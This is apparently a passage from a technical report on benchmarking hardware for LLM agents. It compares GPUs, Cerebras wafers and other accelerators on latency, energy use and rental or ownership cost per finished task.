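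Starting an agent can take longer than running its tools. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of 144 tasks, the model took 40–45% of the total time and tools took 13–24%. Starting the agent and its container, the isolated environment it works in, took the remaining 31–48%. TEAS would miss this delay if it started timing at the agent's first request, and it could more than double its figure for tool wait if it counted start-up as part of that wait. EPCC does not say how it treats start-up.

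Subagents also make tool time hard to define. Yuan and colleagues count everything a subagent does as part of the main agent's tool call. With one model, subagent calls on the general questions averaged 916 seconds each, and much of that was presumably spent running the model. Under this definition, a faster accelerator would reduce "tool wait" without making any tool faster. TEAS would need to count a subagent's model calls as model compute for its split to help a buyer choose between a better CPU and a better accelerator.

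In Yuan and colleagues' live runs, decode took 91–99% of the model's time as long as the cache stayed in memory. The average input was 54 to 560 times as long as the output, but the new part of the input was only 1.5 to 7.3 times as long. This supports the earlier caution about calculations that ignore prefix caching. For these agents, a chip with much faster prefill would save little time unless the cache no longer fit in memory.

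### What a faster chip is worth

Suppose a task takes 100 seconds, with 60 spent on model compute and 40 spent waiting for tools. A chip that runs the model twice as fast cuts the compute to 30 seconds but doesn't shorten the tool wait. The task then takes 70 seconds, so it runs about 1.43 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast chip would leave the 40 seconds of tool wait, which limits the speedup to 2.5 times.

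This is a case of Amdahl's law, a general rule about speeding up part of a process:

gain = 1 ÷ (t + (1 − t) ÷ s)

Here t is the share of time spent on tools and s is how many times faster the new chip runs the model. For a chip that is twice as fast, the shares from the live studies give these results:

| Agent | Share of time outside the model | Gain from a chip twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 4% | 1.92 times |
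| General questions with web search | 29% | 1.55 times |
| Worked example | 40% | 1.43 times |
| Coding agent with a small model on an H200 | 65% | 1.21 times |
| Desktop agent | 70% | 1.18 times |
| Machine-learning research agent | 90% | 1.05 times |

A buyer whose agents resemble those in the last row would waste money on a faster accelerator for the language model. A replay with realistic pauses could also show this, but AA-AgentPerf's longest pause is five seconds. In *AgentCgroup*, the average shell command took 4–6 seconds and the average subagent call took about 18.

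The formula applies to one agent's waiting time. On a shared machine, the accelerator can serve other agents while one waits for a tool. A chip that is twice as fast might then complete nearly twice as many tasks per hour, but the CPU would have to run more tools at once. In the worked example, an agent spends 40% of its time on tools with the old chip and 57% with the new one. With 32 agents, about 13 are using tools at any moment with the old chip and 18 with the new one.

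A tool call may need more than one CPU core. *AgentLens* (2026) found that tool calls are infrequent but demanding, and that a coding agent called SWE-agent kept an average of 1.33 cores busy during its calls. At that rate, the 32 agents would need about 17 cores with the old chip and 24 with the new. On a server with 20 spare cores, the tools would slow down with the new chip and part of the gain would disappear, which a replay with fixed pauses would not show.

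### Tests of the CPU alone

Hardware reviewers and manufacturers have begun to test CPUs specifically for agents. On 29 October 2026, *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026) presented a first attempt by the website Tom's Hardware to measure the throughput of agent workloads without a GPU.

Ten days earlier, the chip designer Arm had published results for its AGI CPU. Uko (2026), in *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack*, reports that the chip was on average 20% faster than AMD's EPYC 9755 across seven agent workloads. Arm sells the chip and developed the test method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, although the headline on Uko's article calls the analysis independent.

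Arm's claim of nearly twice the performance per rack is based on a model rather than a measurement. If each chip is 20% faster, the rest of the advantage must come from fitting about two-thirds more chips into the rack, which depends on assumptions about power and space. The per-rack figure is a poor guide to how quickly one agent will finish.

*Arm AGI CPU crushes AMD in new agentic AI benchmark* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that the chip started agents' isolated environments up to 45% faster than another AMD processor, the EPYC 9965. Combining these figures with the live studies gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If tools take 13–24% of a task, a CPU that runs them 20% faster shortens the task by only 2–4%. If start-up takes 40%, starting 45% faster saves up to 12%. A benchmark that ignored start-up could therefore miss the CPU's main advantage for short tasks in new containers.

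### The same work or the whole machine

The main advantage of replay is that differences in an agent's behaviour can't be mistaken for differences between machines. Live agents can behave very differently even on the same hardware. When Yuan and colleagues ran Google's Gemma model on a set of data tasks without its reasoning mode, it averaged 109 turns per task, and one task took 786. With reasoning on, it averaged 18. Without reasoning, the model got stuck trying to edit files, and 95% of its attempts failed. A few runs like this could dominate the average cost of a small sample. TEAS could limit their effect by capping the number of turns and publishing medians as well as averages.

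The number of tasks an agent completes also varies between repeated runs. In *AgBench*, Han and Saikumar (2026) tested agents on two personal computers with a set of 60 tasks. When they repeated some of the tests, the number of successes varied by up to six across three runs, or ten percentage points, which is enough to hide a real difference between two chips. Running the 60 tasks once in every setup took about 440 hours of machine time. TEAS covers more kinds of hardware, which may be why it has small samples.

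The same study also contains the best argument for live runs. On a PC with an RTX 5090, a local model completed 35 of the 60 tasks when it worked on one at a time, but only 12 when it worked on eight at once. The chip, model and numerical precision were the same. One possible reason is that more tasks ran into the two-hour time limit. A replay would have shown slower replies at the higher load, and could have shown higher throughput, but it would not have shown that the model completed about two-thirds fewer tasks.

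Han and Saikumar therefore report "goodput", the number of tasks completed successfully per unit of time. They compare speed only on tasks that every setup completed under the same conditions. This prevents a machine from looking fast because its agents gave up on the hard tasks, although it leaves those tasks out of the average. TEAS could use both measures, which would show the effect of overload much better than a check that only removes broken runs.

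A machine's advantage can also depend on which agent it runs. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared a workstation and two servers on five software tasks. The hardware made only a modest difference for simple setups, but a high-end server was up to 3.4 times as fast as the workstation when several agents worked together. Neither replay nor live testing can give a single figure for how much better a machine is for agents in general.

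Prefix caching also varies between agents. Chang and colleagues found that up to 99% of Claude Code's input came from the cache, compared with 1% or less for a research agent that rearranged its prompts at every step. That agent needs much more prefill and gains little from keeping old caches in memory, so a machine's score on coding sessions is a poor guide to how well it will run such an agent, even if the test is precise.

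### What TEAS gains and risks by timing tools

Besides guiding upgrades, measuring how long tools take to run would let TEAS detect servers whose CPUs are too weak for the number of agents their accelerators can support. Neither AA-AgentPerf nor AgentX can currently do this. Artificial Analysis plans to add tests of how fast CPUs run tools, which suggests that it also sees this gap.

The main risk is that a comparison of accelerators becomes a comparison of servers. If an AMD accelerator comes with a fast CPU and an unfamiliar accelerator comes with a slow one, the second system may finish later even if its accelerator is better. That result is useful to someone buying the complete server, but misleading to someone who could choose another CPU. TEAS should therefore name the CPU in every result, and ideally test different accelerators with the same one.

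Tools that use the internet also pose a problem, because a slow website can make any machine look bad. Raj and colleagues found that the time to fetch web pages varied widely, so they used stored copies in their throughput tests. TEAS could do the same for any task that needs the web. The tool wait would be shorter than in real use, but it would depend on the machine rather than that day's web traffic.

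TEAS could also combine the two designs. Its researchers could record live sessions on one machine, then replay those sessions and run the same tasks live on every machine. If a machine did well in the replay but badly in the live runs, they could check whether its CPU was slow or its agents had taken more turns. This would take more machine time, but they could limit it by replaying many sessions and running fewer tasks live. EPCC already promises versioned workloads and open pipelines. If it published the recordings with them, a chip maker could test a new accelerator on exactly the same work before the accelerator's software could run a complete agent.

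## What measurements on chips other than GPUs show

The agent tests described so far ran on NVIDIA and AMD hardware, apart from a few on CPUs. EPCC promises to add chips from Cerebras and Tenstorrent. Researchers have already measured both companies' chips and several other designs, but with single requests, training runs and isolated calculations rather than agents.

Independent figures for chips other than GPUs are scarce, partly because few people own them. NVIDIA's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. TEAS's list omits Google and Amazon, which are probably the two largest alternatives to NVIDIA.

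### Cerebras: memory beside the arithmetic

Chip factories normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into dozens of chips. Cerebras makes one chip from almost the whole wafer. Its current processor, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 900,000 small cores, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Each core has about 48 kilobytes of fast memory beside it. This memory totals 44 GB, and the cores can read it at 21 million GB per second, more than 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100.

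The wafer should be very fast at decode because, unlike a GPU, it doesn't have to fetch parameters from separate memory chips. Its published peak of 125,000 TFLOP/s puts its dividing line at about six operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100. Decode for one agent needs about one operation per byte, so in theory a handful of agents would bring the wafer to its arithmetic limit, while a GPU would keep gaining from larger batches.

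The wafer's weakness is its memory capacity. With LLaMA-3.1-8B loaded, it would have 28 GB free for KV caches, enough for six sessions of 32,768 tokens. One H100 has room for 14 such sessions. The CS-3, the machine built around the wafer, also uses about as much power as 20 GPUs.

A CS-3 can stream a larger model's parameters from external memory, but this is slow for a single user. *MLSYSIM* calculates the speed for a model with 180 billion parameters, using an estimated streaming speed because Cerebras has not published one. Each token would take 300 milliseconds, compared with 21.5 milliseconds on five H100s. With about 41,700 requests at once, the CS-3 would generate 139,000 tokens per second, but each request would have only about one megabyte of on-chip memory. That holds eight tokens of LLaMA-3.1-8B's cache, which is too few for agents to work.

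### Tenstorrent: a grid that passes data along

Tenstorrent also builds its chips as grids of small cores, each with its own memory, but it keeps the model's parameters in ordinary memory outside the chip, as GPU makers do. Each core contains five tiny processors. Two move data in and out while the other three run the arithmetic units, so new data can arrive during a calculation. A core can also pass its result to another core without sending it through external memory.

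Programmers have to write software that uses this feature. In *Operator Fusion for LLM Inference on the Tensix Architecture*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) joined pairs of operations so that the first operation's result stayed on the chip. On Tenstorrent's Wormhole card, this cut the time for one layer by 3.6–7.9% in three small Qwen models, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

The design should help prefill more than decode. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes up 34 MB. When a chip decodes for one agent, the data passing through that matrix takes up only 8 KB, so the design can save little traffic. During prefill of a 10,000-token prompt, the data grows to 82 MB.

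The available comparisons with GPUs don't test this prediction. *Assessing Tenstorrent's RISC-V MatMul Acceleration Capabilities* (Pizzini Cavagna, Cesarini and Bartolini, 2025) timed only matrix multiplication on the Grayskull e75, Tenstorrent's smallest card. NVIDIA's A100 and older V100 were faster. The Grayskull did more arithmetic per watt than the A100 at reduced precision, but less at its highest precision.

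*Numerical Kernels on a Spatial Accelerator* (2026) covers a scientific equation solver on one of the Wormhole card's two chips. With 32-bit numbers on both chips, the solver ran 8.8 times slower than on an H100. It ran 4.3 times slower when the Wormhole chip used 16-bit numbers and the H100 still used 32-bit numbers. Neither study is enough to work out how fast a Tenstorrent card would run an agent.

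### Eight platforms compared

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared five less common accelerators with NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300. The five were the CS-3; SambaNova's SN-40, which engineers can reconfigure for each model; Groq's chip, which has only on-chip memory; Intel's first Gaudi; and Google's TPU v5e. The main speed test ran LLaMA-3.1-8B with few requests at once.

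| System | Time per token (H100 = 100%) | Idle power, as a share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 23% | 80% |
| Groq | 30% | not reported |
| SambaNova | 49% | 40% (older SN-30) |
| NVIDIA H100 | 100% | 20% |

The best platform changed with batch size, sequence length and model size. This finding comes mostly from calculation, because some machines did not allow changes to the batch size. For Llama-3.1-70B with 128,000 tokens of context, the CS-3 had the best combination of speed and energy use at small batch sizes. As batches grew, SambaNova, the MI300, the H100 and the TPU overtook it, sooner in prefill than in decode. With the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the H100 and MI300 were competitive with the CS-3 even at a batch size of one.

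Llama-3.1-70B needs between two and 576 chips, depending on the platform. Groq's chips hold just 0.23 GB of memory each, and they were among the best for decode only when Golden and colleagues ignored the time spent sending data between chips.

The CS-3's high idle power makes it a poor choice for occasional use. Golden and colleagues estimate that it has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. They also report that moving a byte across the wafer takes 34,454 times less energy than moving it between H100s. That figure needs checking, because their printed formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying them.

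### When the fastest chip is also the cheapest to run

*MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to test the TEAS team's statement that the cheapest chip and the fastest "are rarely the same", at least if energy is used as a proxy for cost. The researchers, from Edinburgh and Microsoft, wrote a new program for running models on the WSE-3 and compared it with H200 GPUs. They scaled up the GPU results to 20 H200s for each CS-3 so that both sides used about the same power.

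With both systems set up for speed, gpt-oss-20b gave each user 2,770 tokens per second on the wafers and 393 on the GPUs. In prefill the GPUs were faster, at 80,264 tokens per second against 47,018, and used about one-eighteenth as much energy per token. Applying these rates to the three requests from the earlier roofline example gives:

| Request | Time, GPUs | Time, wafers | Energy, GPUs | Energy, wafers |
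|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: 187 tokens in, 299 out | 0.76 s | 0.11 s | 3,900 J | 600 J |
| Agent turn: 10,000 in, 32 out, nothing in the cache | 0.20 s | 0.22 s | 720 J | 5,700 J |
| Agent turn: 10,000 in, 32 out, all but 300 in the cache | 0.08 s | 0.02 s | 410 J | 220 J |

These rough figures assume that speeds measured with 4,000 tokens of context hold at other lengths, and that the wafers can keep an agent's cache between turns. In each row, the faster system also uses less energy. The same is true in 12 of the 16 comparisons He and colleagues publish, which cover four models, two phases and two ways of setting up the machines.

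That seems to contradict the TEAS team, but the GPUs were lightly loaded. Even in the decode tests meant to maximise throughput, each GPU handled only two requests at a time for one model and eight for the other three, calculated by dividing the GPUs' total output by each user's speed. At the rate an H100 reached with gpt-oss-20b in Lau and colleagues' chat test, 80 GPUs would produce about 300,000 tokens per second. The four CS-3s that He and colleagues count as equal to 80 GPUs produced 173,000. The chat prompts were shorter, which favours the GPUs, but under a heavy load the GPUs would probably use less energy per token, while the wafers would still give each user faster replies.

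The trade-off that the TEAS team describes therefore appears when machines are busy. For one user or a few, a single machine can be both the fastest and the cheapest to power, so "rarely" is too strong for lightly loaded machines. Including purchase prices could change this conclusion, and He and colleagues used rated rather than measured power.

Since each design is good at a different phase, a buyer might combine them. *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured A100s and a WSE-3 separately, then simulated them working together, with the GPUs doing prefill and the wafer doing decode. Together they could process more than they could independently. But the best ratio of GPUs to wafers depended on the request, and a ratio chosen for 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens didn't help with some other combinations.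 An agent's ratio of new input to output changes from turn to turn, so a fixed mix would often leave either the GPUs or the wafers idle.

### How much of the result is software

Golden and colleagues attribute most of the speed differences they measured to hardware. They tried 13 versions of Groq's software over six months and saw no significant change. Switching off optimisations made an H100 up to 2.14 times slower, which is a smaller difference than the one between the H100 and the CS-3.

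He and colleagues found that software made a much larger difference on the wafer. They compared their program with an earlier one from *WaferLLM* (2025). With gpt-oss-20b, the maximum output rose from 5,272 to 172,614 tokens per second, a 33-fold increase on the same type of chip. But the speed for a single user fell slightly, from 2,980 to 2,770.

Both findings can be right, because software matters far more when a machine serves many users. The earlier program could not replace a finished request with a new one, so it padded short replies to the length of the longest in the batch. With eight chats in a batch, about half the decode computation was padding. The earlier program also left parts of the wafer idle, which the new program uses for other requests. A test with one agent would show almost none of this improvement. TEAS's results for Cerebras could therefore depend heavily on the choice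 of program.

Software also limits which models fit. The parameters of gpt-oss-20b take up far less than 44 GB, but He and colleagues needed four wafers for it because every core stores its own copy of the program. gpt-oss-120b needs eight, so they measured parts of it on two wafers and projected the rest. With this program, EPCC's four CS-3s could run gpt-oss-20b but not gpt-oss-120b, although Cerebras's own software may have different limits.

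In *DABench-LLM*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found similar limits when they tested training on older Cerebras, SambaNova and Graphcore machines. Graphcore's chip reached the highest share of its peak arithmetic speed, up to 41%, but ran out of memory at about 70 million parameters. The Cerebras WSE-2 reached about 20% of its peak and could hold about 500 million parameters. It could train larger models by streaming their parameters, with about 20% lower throughput in the one case tested.

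Golden and colleagues report that it took about a year and a half to get a LLaMA model working on nine Groq racks, and even then they could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. Compiling a model for Groq could take more than 4,500 seconds. On their CS-3, they couldn't change the batch size. If TEAS's researchers face similar problems, they may have to publish fewer settings for newer chips than for GPUs, and a single setting may not show a chip's best performance.

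### What a comparison "without generation bias" would require

To make its comparison fair, *WaferLLM* tested Cerebras's WSE-2 against an A100, which the same manufacturer made with the same 7-nanometre process. The WSE-2 decoded 38 times as fast as the A100 and produced 1.7 times as many tokens per unit of energy. These figures imply that it drew about 22 times as much power, so the chips were of the same generation but very different in size.

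He and colleagues first matched the systems by chip area. They later switched to power, which is more useful to a buyer, because a data centre's power supply limits how many machines it can hold. But the H200 serves far fewer agents per megawatt than NVIDIA's newer GB300 racks, so a wafer that beats the H200 by a factor of two may do worse than the GPUs a buyer would choose today.

Limited access to these chips also biases the measurements. Golden and colleagues used the first generation of Gaudi because Amazon's cloud offered nothing newer. They timed SambaNova's SN-40 through the company's online service and measured power on the older SN-30. Users of such a service can't see how many chips are working on a request or how many other customers are sharing them. EPCC would avoid this problem for Cerebras by testing on its own CS-3s.

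Number formats are just as hard to equalise. Pizzini Cavagna and his co-authors raised the Grayskull's speed from 14.7 to 49.8 TFLOP/s by moving from 32-bit numbers to a four-bit format with less exact arithmetic. In the *DABench-LLM* tests, lower-precision or mixed formats sped up SambaNova's machine by 34%, Graphcore's by 22% and Cerebras's by 11%. If TEAS required one format everywhere, it would penalise chips built for another, but if it let each chip use its fastest format, it would also have to measure the loss of accuracy.

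Hu and colleagues chose not to rank the platforms in *DABench-LLM* because they considered a fair comparison too difficult. TEAS can't avoid ranking platforms, since its purpose is to help people choose. The most practical rule would be to compare the best machines that customers can get from each company on a stated date, at equal power or equal cost, running the best publicly available software. Older chips could appear separately, for people who already own them.

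### Counting operations as chips diverge

Analysts often estimate the world's AI computing capacity by adding up the peak operations per second of all chips sold. US export controls also rate chips partly by peak operations. Peak operations work reasonably well as a measure when most chips are GPUs of similar design, because those chips tend to achieve similar shares of their peak, but they work less well as designs diverge.

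Even the peak figures aren't always comparable. Cerebras's 125,000 TFLOP/s applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, and the company hasn't disclosed a figure for ordinary ones. Golden and colleagues list NVIDIA's sparse figure for the H100, 1,979 TFLOP/s, which is twice the 989 used in the roofline calculations.

In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028. If all of it consisted of CS-3s at 27 kilowatts each, there would be about 28,000 of them. He and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-9B give very different answers to how many H200s that is worth:

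| Measure | Equivalent number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Peak operations | 3.5 million |
| Prefill, set up for throughput | 62,000 |
| Decode, set up for throughput | 1.25 million |
| Decode, set up for speed | 7.2 million |

The decode figures are probably too high because the GPUs were lightly loaded. Even so, the count of operations overstates the wafers' prefill capacity by a factor of more than 50.

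Counting only operations can understate growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, and measured performance can correct some of this error. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that combines chip sales with an index of inference performance. By that estimate, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

TEAS could supply similar measurements for chips that most benchmarks leave out, and these would be most useful if it reported prefill and decode separately. An analyst could then weight the two figures by how people use the chips. But the figures would still depend on the model, the load and the software at the time of the test, and inference results don't measure how well a chip trains models. To estimate total capacity, the analyst would also need to know how many of each chip are in use and how busy they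 are, which no benchmark can measure.

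## What it costs to rent, buy and power the hardware

To turn a speed measurement into a price, a tester needs to know what an hour of the machine costs:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

Spheron's *AI Inference Cost Economics in 2026* (2026) applies this formula to the model Llama 3.1 70B on servers with eight GPUs. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in the conclusions, but the arithmetic is easy to check. In April 2026, eight H100s cost $19.20 an hour and handled about 2,800 tokens per second, or 10.08 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $1.90. At Amazon's price of $55.04 an hour for the same chips, a million tokens cost $5.46.

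Rents also change quickly. Spheron listed an H100 at $2.64 an hour on 24 October 2026 and at $3.96 a month later. Putting its November prices into the formula, with the same speeds, gives:

| Eight GPUs | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens, April | Cost per million tokens, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,400 | $1.67 | $2.27 |
| H100 | 2,800 | $1.90 | $3.14 |
| H200 | 3,600 | $2.80 | $2.96 |
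| B200 | 5,200 | $3.18 | $4.38 |

The H100 was cheaper to rent than the H200 in April but more expensive in November. TEAS should therefore date every rental price it uses and let readers enter their own.

In both months the slowest chip was the cheapest, as TEAS Bench would predict. But these tests used 16-bit numbers, and Spheron estimates that 8-bit numbers would cut the April cost on H100s to between $0.95 and $1.10, below the cost on A100s. The cheapest chip can therefore depend on how far the tester compresses the model, which may also affect how well the agent works.

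### When buying beats renting

A rental price normally covers the machine, its electricity and cooling, and the provider's staff and profit, but the customer can't see how much goes to each. It may also leave out some costs, such as data transfer. According to Spheron, a team that sends 10 terabytes a month out of Amazon's cloud pays about $900 extra.

Someone who buys has to add up the costs separately:

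- the chip, and how many years it will stay useful;
- the host server, with its CPU, main memory and storage;
- the network that connects the machines;
- electricity and cooling;
- staff, repairs and space;
- minus whatever the chip sells for at the end.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years (35,040 hours), which works out to about $0.86 an hour. If it draws 0.7 kilowatts, cooling and other overheads add 30%, and electricity costs $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, power adds about $0.11 an hour (0.7 × 1.3 × $0.12). The owner pays about $0.97 an hour in total, whether or not the chip is in use. A customer who rents the same chip at $1.99 an hour pays only for the hours used, so buying is cheaper if the chip is needed more than about 49% of the time (0.97 ÷ 1.99).

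That threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Owner's cost per hour | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.97 | 49% |
| Chip lasts three years | $1.25 | 63% |
| Chip lasts five years | $0.79 | 40% |
| Owner sells the chip for $5,000 after four years | $0.82 | 41% |
| Share of host and network adds $12,000 | $1.31 | 66% |
| The same, plus $0.18 an hour for staff | $1.49 | 75% |
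| Original example, but rent is $3.96 | $0.97 | 24% |

The staff figure assumes one engineer, paid $100,000 a year, looks after 64 chips. Including host, network and staff costs raises the break-even point from 49% to 75%, so comparing only chip price and rent makes buying look much better than it is.

Spheron's *LLM Inference On-Premise vs GPU Cloud* (2026) puts the range higher still. It concludes that renting is cheaper below 70% utilisation and that buying can be cheaper above 80%, over three years and at the largest cloud companies' prices. Spheron rents out GPUs and so benefits from this conclusion, but the table shows that ordinary assumptions can produce a similar figure.

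A chip's useful life is the hardest of these numbers to predict. Asgar and colleagues' preliminary finding is that H100s can match newer chips on cost when combined with other accelerators, which is a reason to expect chips to stay useful for longer.

### imec's comparison with commercial services

imec priced its 64 programming tasks in three ways: through each model maker's own service, on rented GPUs and on purchased ones. It spread the purchase price over five years and left out power and maintenance. The whole set of tasks cost:

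| Model and hardware | Maker's service | Rented | Owned, always busy | Owned, busy 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, one H200 | $57.67 | $1.62 | $0.43 | $1.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four H200s | $2.13 | $7.19 | $1.90 | $6.33 |
| GLM-5.2, eight B200s | $92.00 | $71.23 | $13.84 | $46.12 |

The purchased server would have to be busy 89% of the time for five years to cost less than the maker's own service for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 15% for GLM-5.2. The gap comes mostly from the services' prices. DeepSeek charges very little for cached input, which makes up most of a coding agent's input, while the service for Qwen3.6 gave no discount for it.

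The same table implies that buying becomes cheaper than renting at about 26% utilisation for the H200s and 19% for the B200s. These break-even points are lower than the 49% in the example because imec assumed a longer hardware life and higher rents. By its figures, one H200 costs about $3.47 an hour to rent and $0.92 an hour to own. Adding $0.11 for electricity would raise the H200's break-even point to 30%, excluding staff costs.

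imec also says that a rented B200 server completes tasks of frontier quality for $1.11 each. That is the cost of each task attempted. At GLM-5.2's success rate of 63.3%, each solved task cost about $1.76, compared with $2.45 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 through its commercial service. Renting still wins, but imec used the load at which each machine was cheapest to run, and developers might find the agents too slow at that load.

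### How busy purchased GPUs are

imec reports that companies' GPUs average 15–22% utilisation when they serve internal developer tools, and cites two sources. The evidence behind the range is weaker than that description suggests.

One source, Spheron's article, bases the 22% on a single customer scenario. In it, an internal tool with 500 daily users is busy from nine to six on weekdays and almost idle otherwise. Spheron also gives 15–30% as typical of servers that process requests in fixed batches, but doesn't say where the range comes from.

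imec's other source is a VentureBeat article with "5% GPU utilization" in its headline. That matches a figure from Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud servers and measured tens of thousands of its customers' server clusters before they switched the software on. The 5% is an average for GPUs doing all kinds of work, so it says little about coding agents. The best cluster in the report, with 136 H200s, reached 49%.

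"Utilisation" also has two meanings here. Cast AI measured how much of a GPU's capacity was being used, but the break-even calculation depends on the share of hours the buyer would otherwise pay to rent it. A GPU that answers a request every few minutes during office hours might be 5% utilised, yet a customer would have to rent it for 45 of the 168 hours in a week, or 27%. In the example above, renting that GPU would cost less than buying it if the rent were $1.99 an hour, but more if it were $3.96.

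Spheron calculates that 500 million tokens a month would cost about $950 on eight H100s at April prices, compared with $5,000 from a commercial service. This assumes the customer rents the server only for the 50 hours the work takes. Keeping the server on all month costs $14,016, or $28 per million tokens, which makes the commercial service much cheaper.

TEAS can measure how much work a machine does when it is busy, but not how busy a particular buyer will keep it. Since its cost model covers both renting and buying, its results would be most useful if they showed costs at several levels of utilisation. imec notes that companies can raise utilisation by scheduling automated agents to run overnight.

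### Rated and measured power

In the example, electricity makes up only 11 of the owner's 97 cents, but it matters more in a data centre with a fixed power supply.

Estimates of energy use often start from a chip's rated power, or thermal design power. *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (2024) explains that this is the most heat the chip gives off when running at its limit, and that definitions vary by manufacturer. *MLPerf Power* (2024), which describes an energy benchmark, rejects rated power as a substitute for measurement.

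It also warns against measuring only the accelerator's energy use. Research cited in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPU readings missed 41–45% of the energy used by a server running agents. If that share held elsewhere, servers whose GPUs draw one megawatt would draw 1.7 to 1.8 megawatts in total, before cooling. AA-AgentPerf's original results per megawatt counted only accelerator power, so they could favour a system that leaves more work to its CPUs.

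Cost estimates usually account for cooling with power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its computers. The factor of 1.3 in the example is one such ratio. It is useful for calculating an owner's electricity bill, but *MLPerf Power* points out that it describes the efficiency of the building, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two chips in the same building.

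Software settings can matter as much as the choice of chip. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung and Liu, 2025) measured 40 model designs on six kinds of task. Automatically recommended settings could sometimes cut energy use by more than 40% without changing what the model computed. Once TEAS adds measured energy, a 20% difference in energy use between two chips could easily come from the settings.

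### Energy for each finished task

Abkin and colleagues more recently measured the energy agents use and found that reducing the energy per token can increase the total for a task. They compared 4-bit and 8-bit quantised versions of two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Devstral Small 2, on NVIDIA A100s. Quantisation rounds a model's parameters to fewer bits. The agents worked on 29 tasks, from database questions to bug fixes, and automatic checks decided whether each attempt succeeded.

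The 4-bit versions used 6–16% less energy per output token on average than the 8-bit versions, but on some tasks they used clearly more energy per completed task. The median increase on those tasks was 66%, and in the worst case the 4-bit version used 3.5 times as much energy. The agents made badly formed tool calls, reran tests that had already passed, and submitted wrong answers that wasted the whole attempt.

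The comparison depends on three ratios, each dividing the 4-bit figure by the 8-bit one:

energy per completed task = energy per token × tokens per completed task × overhead

Overhead is the energy used by the whole task, including tools and waiting, divided by the energy used by the model's calls. In one task, agents summarised sales by type of customer. The 4-bit version of the model used 14% less energy per token and had 6% lower overhead, but it needed 59% more tokens. As a result, it used about 29% more energy per completed task (0.86 × 0.94 × 1.59 ≈ 1.29). Both versions succeeded in all ten attempts.

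Failed attempts also use energy that has to be paid for. Agents that succeed half the time make an average of one failed attempt per completed task, and those that succeed a quarter of the time make three.

Less compression isn't necessarily better. Abkin and colleagues never found that the uncompressed 16-bit model clearly used less energy than the compressed ones, and the 4-bit versions of the two models did badly on different tasks.

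### Cost for each finished task

Money works the same way:

cost per finished task = cost per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Consider two invented setups:

| | Setup X | Setup Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1.0 million | 1.3 million |
| Share of tasks finished | 80% | 70% |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $1.04 |
| Cost per finished task | $1.25 | $1.49 |

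Y costs 20% less than X per token but 19% more per finished task. To match X, Y's price would have to fall to about 67 cents per million tokens. TEAS runs whole tasks, so it could count the extra tokens Y uses and report a cost per attempted task of $1.00 for X and $1.04 for Y. The rest of the gap would appear only if TEAS also divided the cost by the share of tasks finished.

A success rate is also incomplete without a cost. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 53 programming tasks. Four combinations of model and reasoning effort each solved 64% of the tasks, but their average cost per task ranged from $0.95 to $7.24.

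### Whether compressed models make worse agents

Setup Y assumes that a cheaper configuration works for longer and fails more often. In most recent tests of 4-bit models, the longer work was easier to detect than the extra failures.

The clearest case is *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models as customer-service agents for a shop or a phone company, in ten combinations of model and company. Reducing the parameters from 16 bits to four did not significantly change the final score in any combination. In the worst one, Gemma-4-31B working for the phone company, failed tool calls per conversation rose from 1.45 to 3.64 and total tool calls rose by 29%. The score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation. Counting only successes with at most two failed calls would have increased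 the drop to 16.7 points.

If each call cost about the same, 29% more calls would cancel out a 20% saving per token. But failed calls rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations, and compression barely affected the Qwen-3.6 models, which rarely made failed calls before it. A prompt that helped the agent correct failed calls also removed nearly all the damage compression did to Gemma.

Coding agents can change their behaviour in a similar way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 115 competition problems, three times each. Compressing the models to four bits caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, although the largest model dropped by about three points. Before compression, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after running it. With one 4-bit method, it solved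 none without running its code and 25 after running it. The total fell by only two, but every success now needed at least one tool call.

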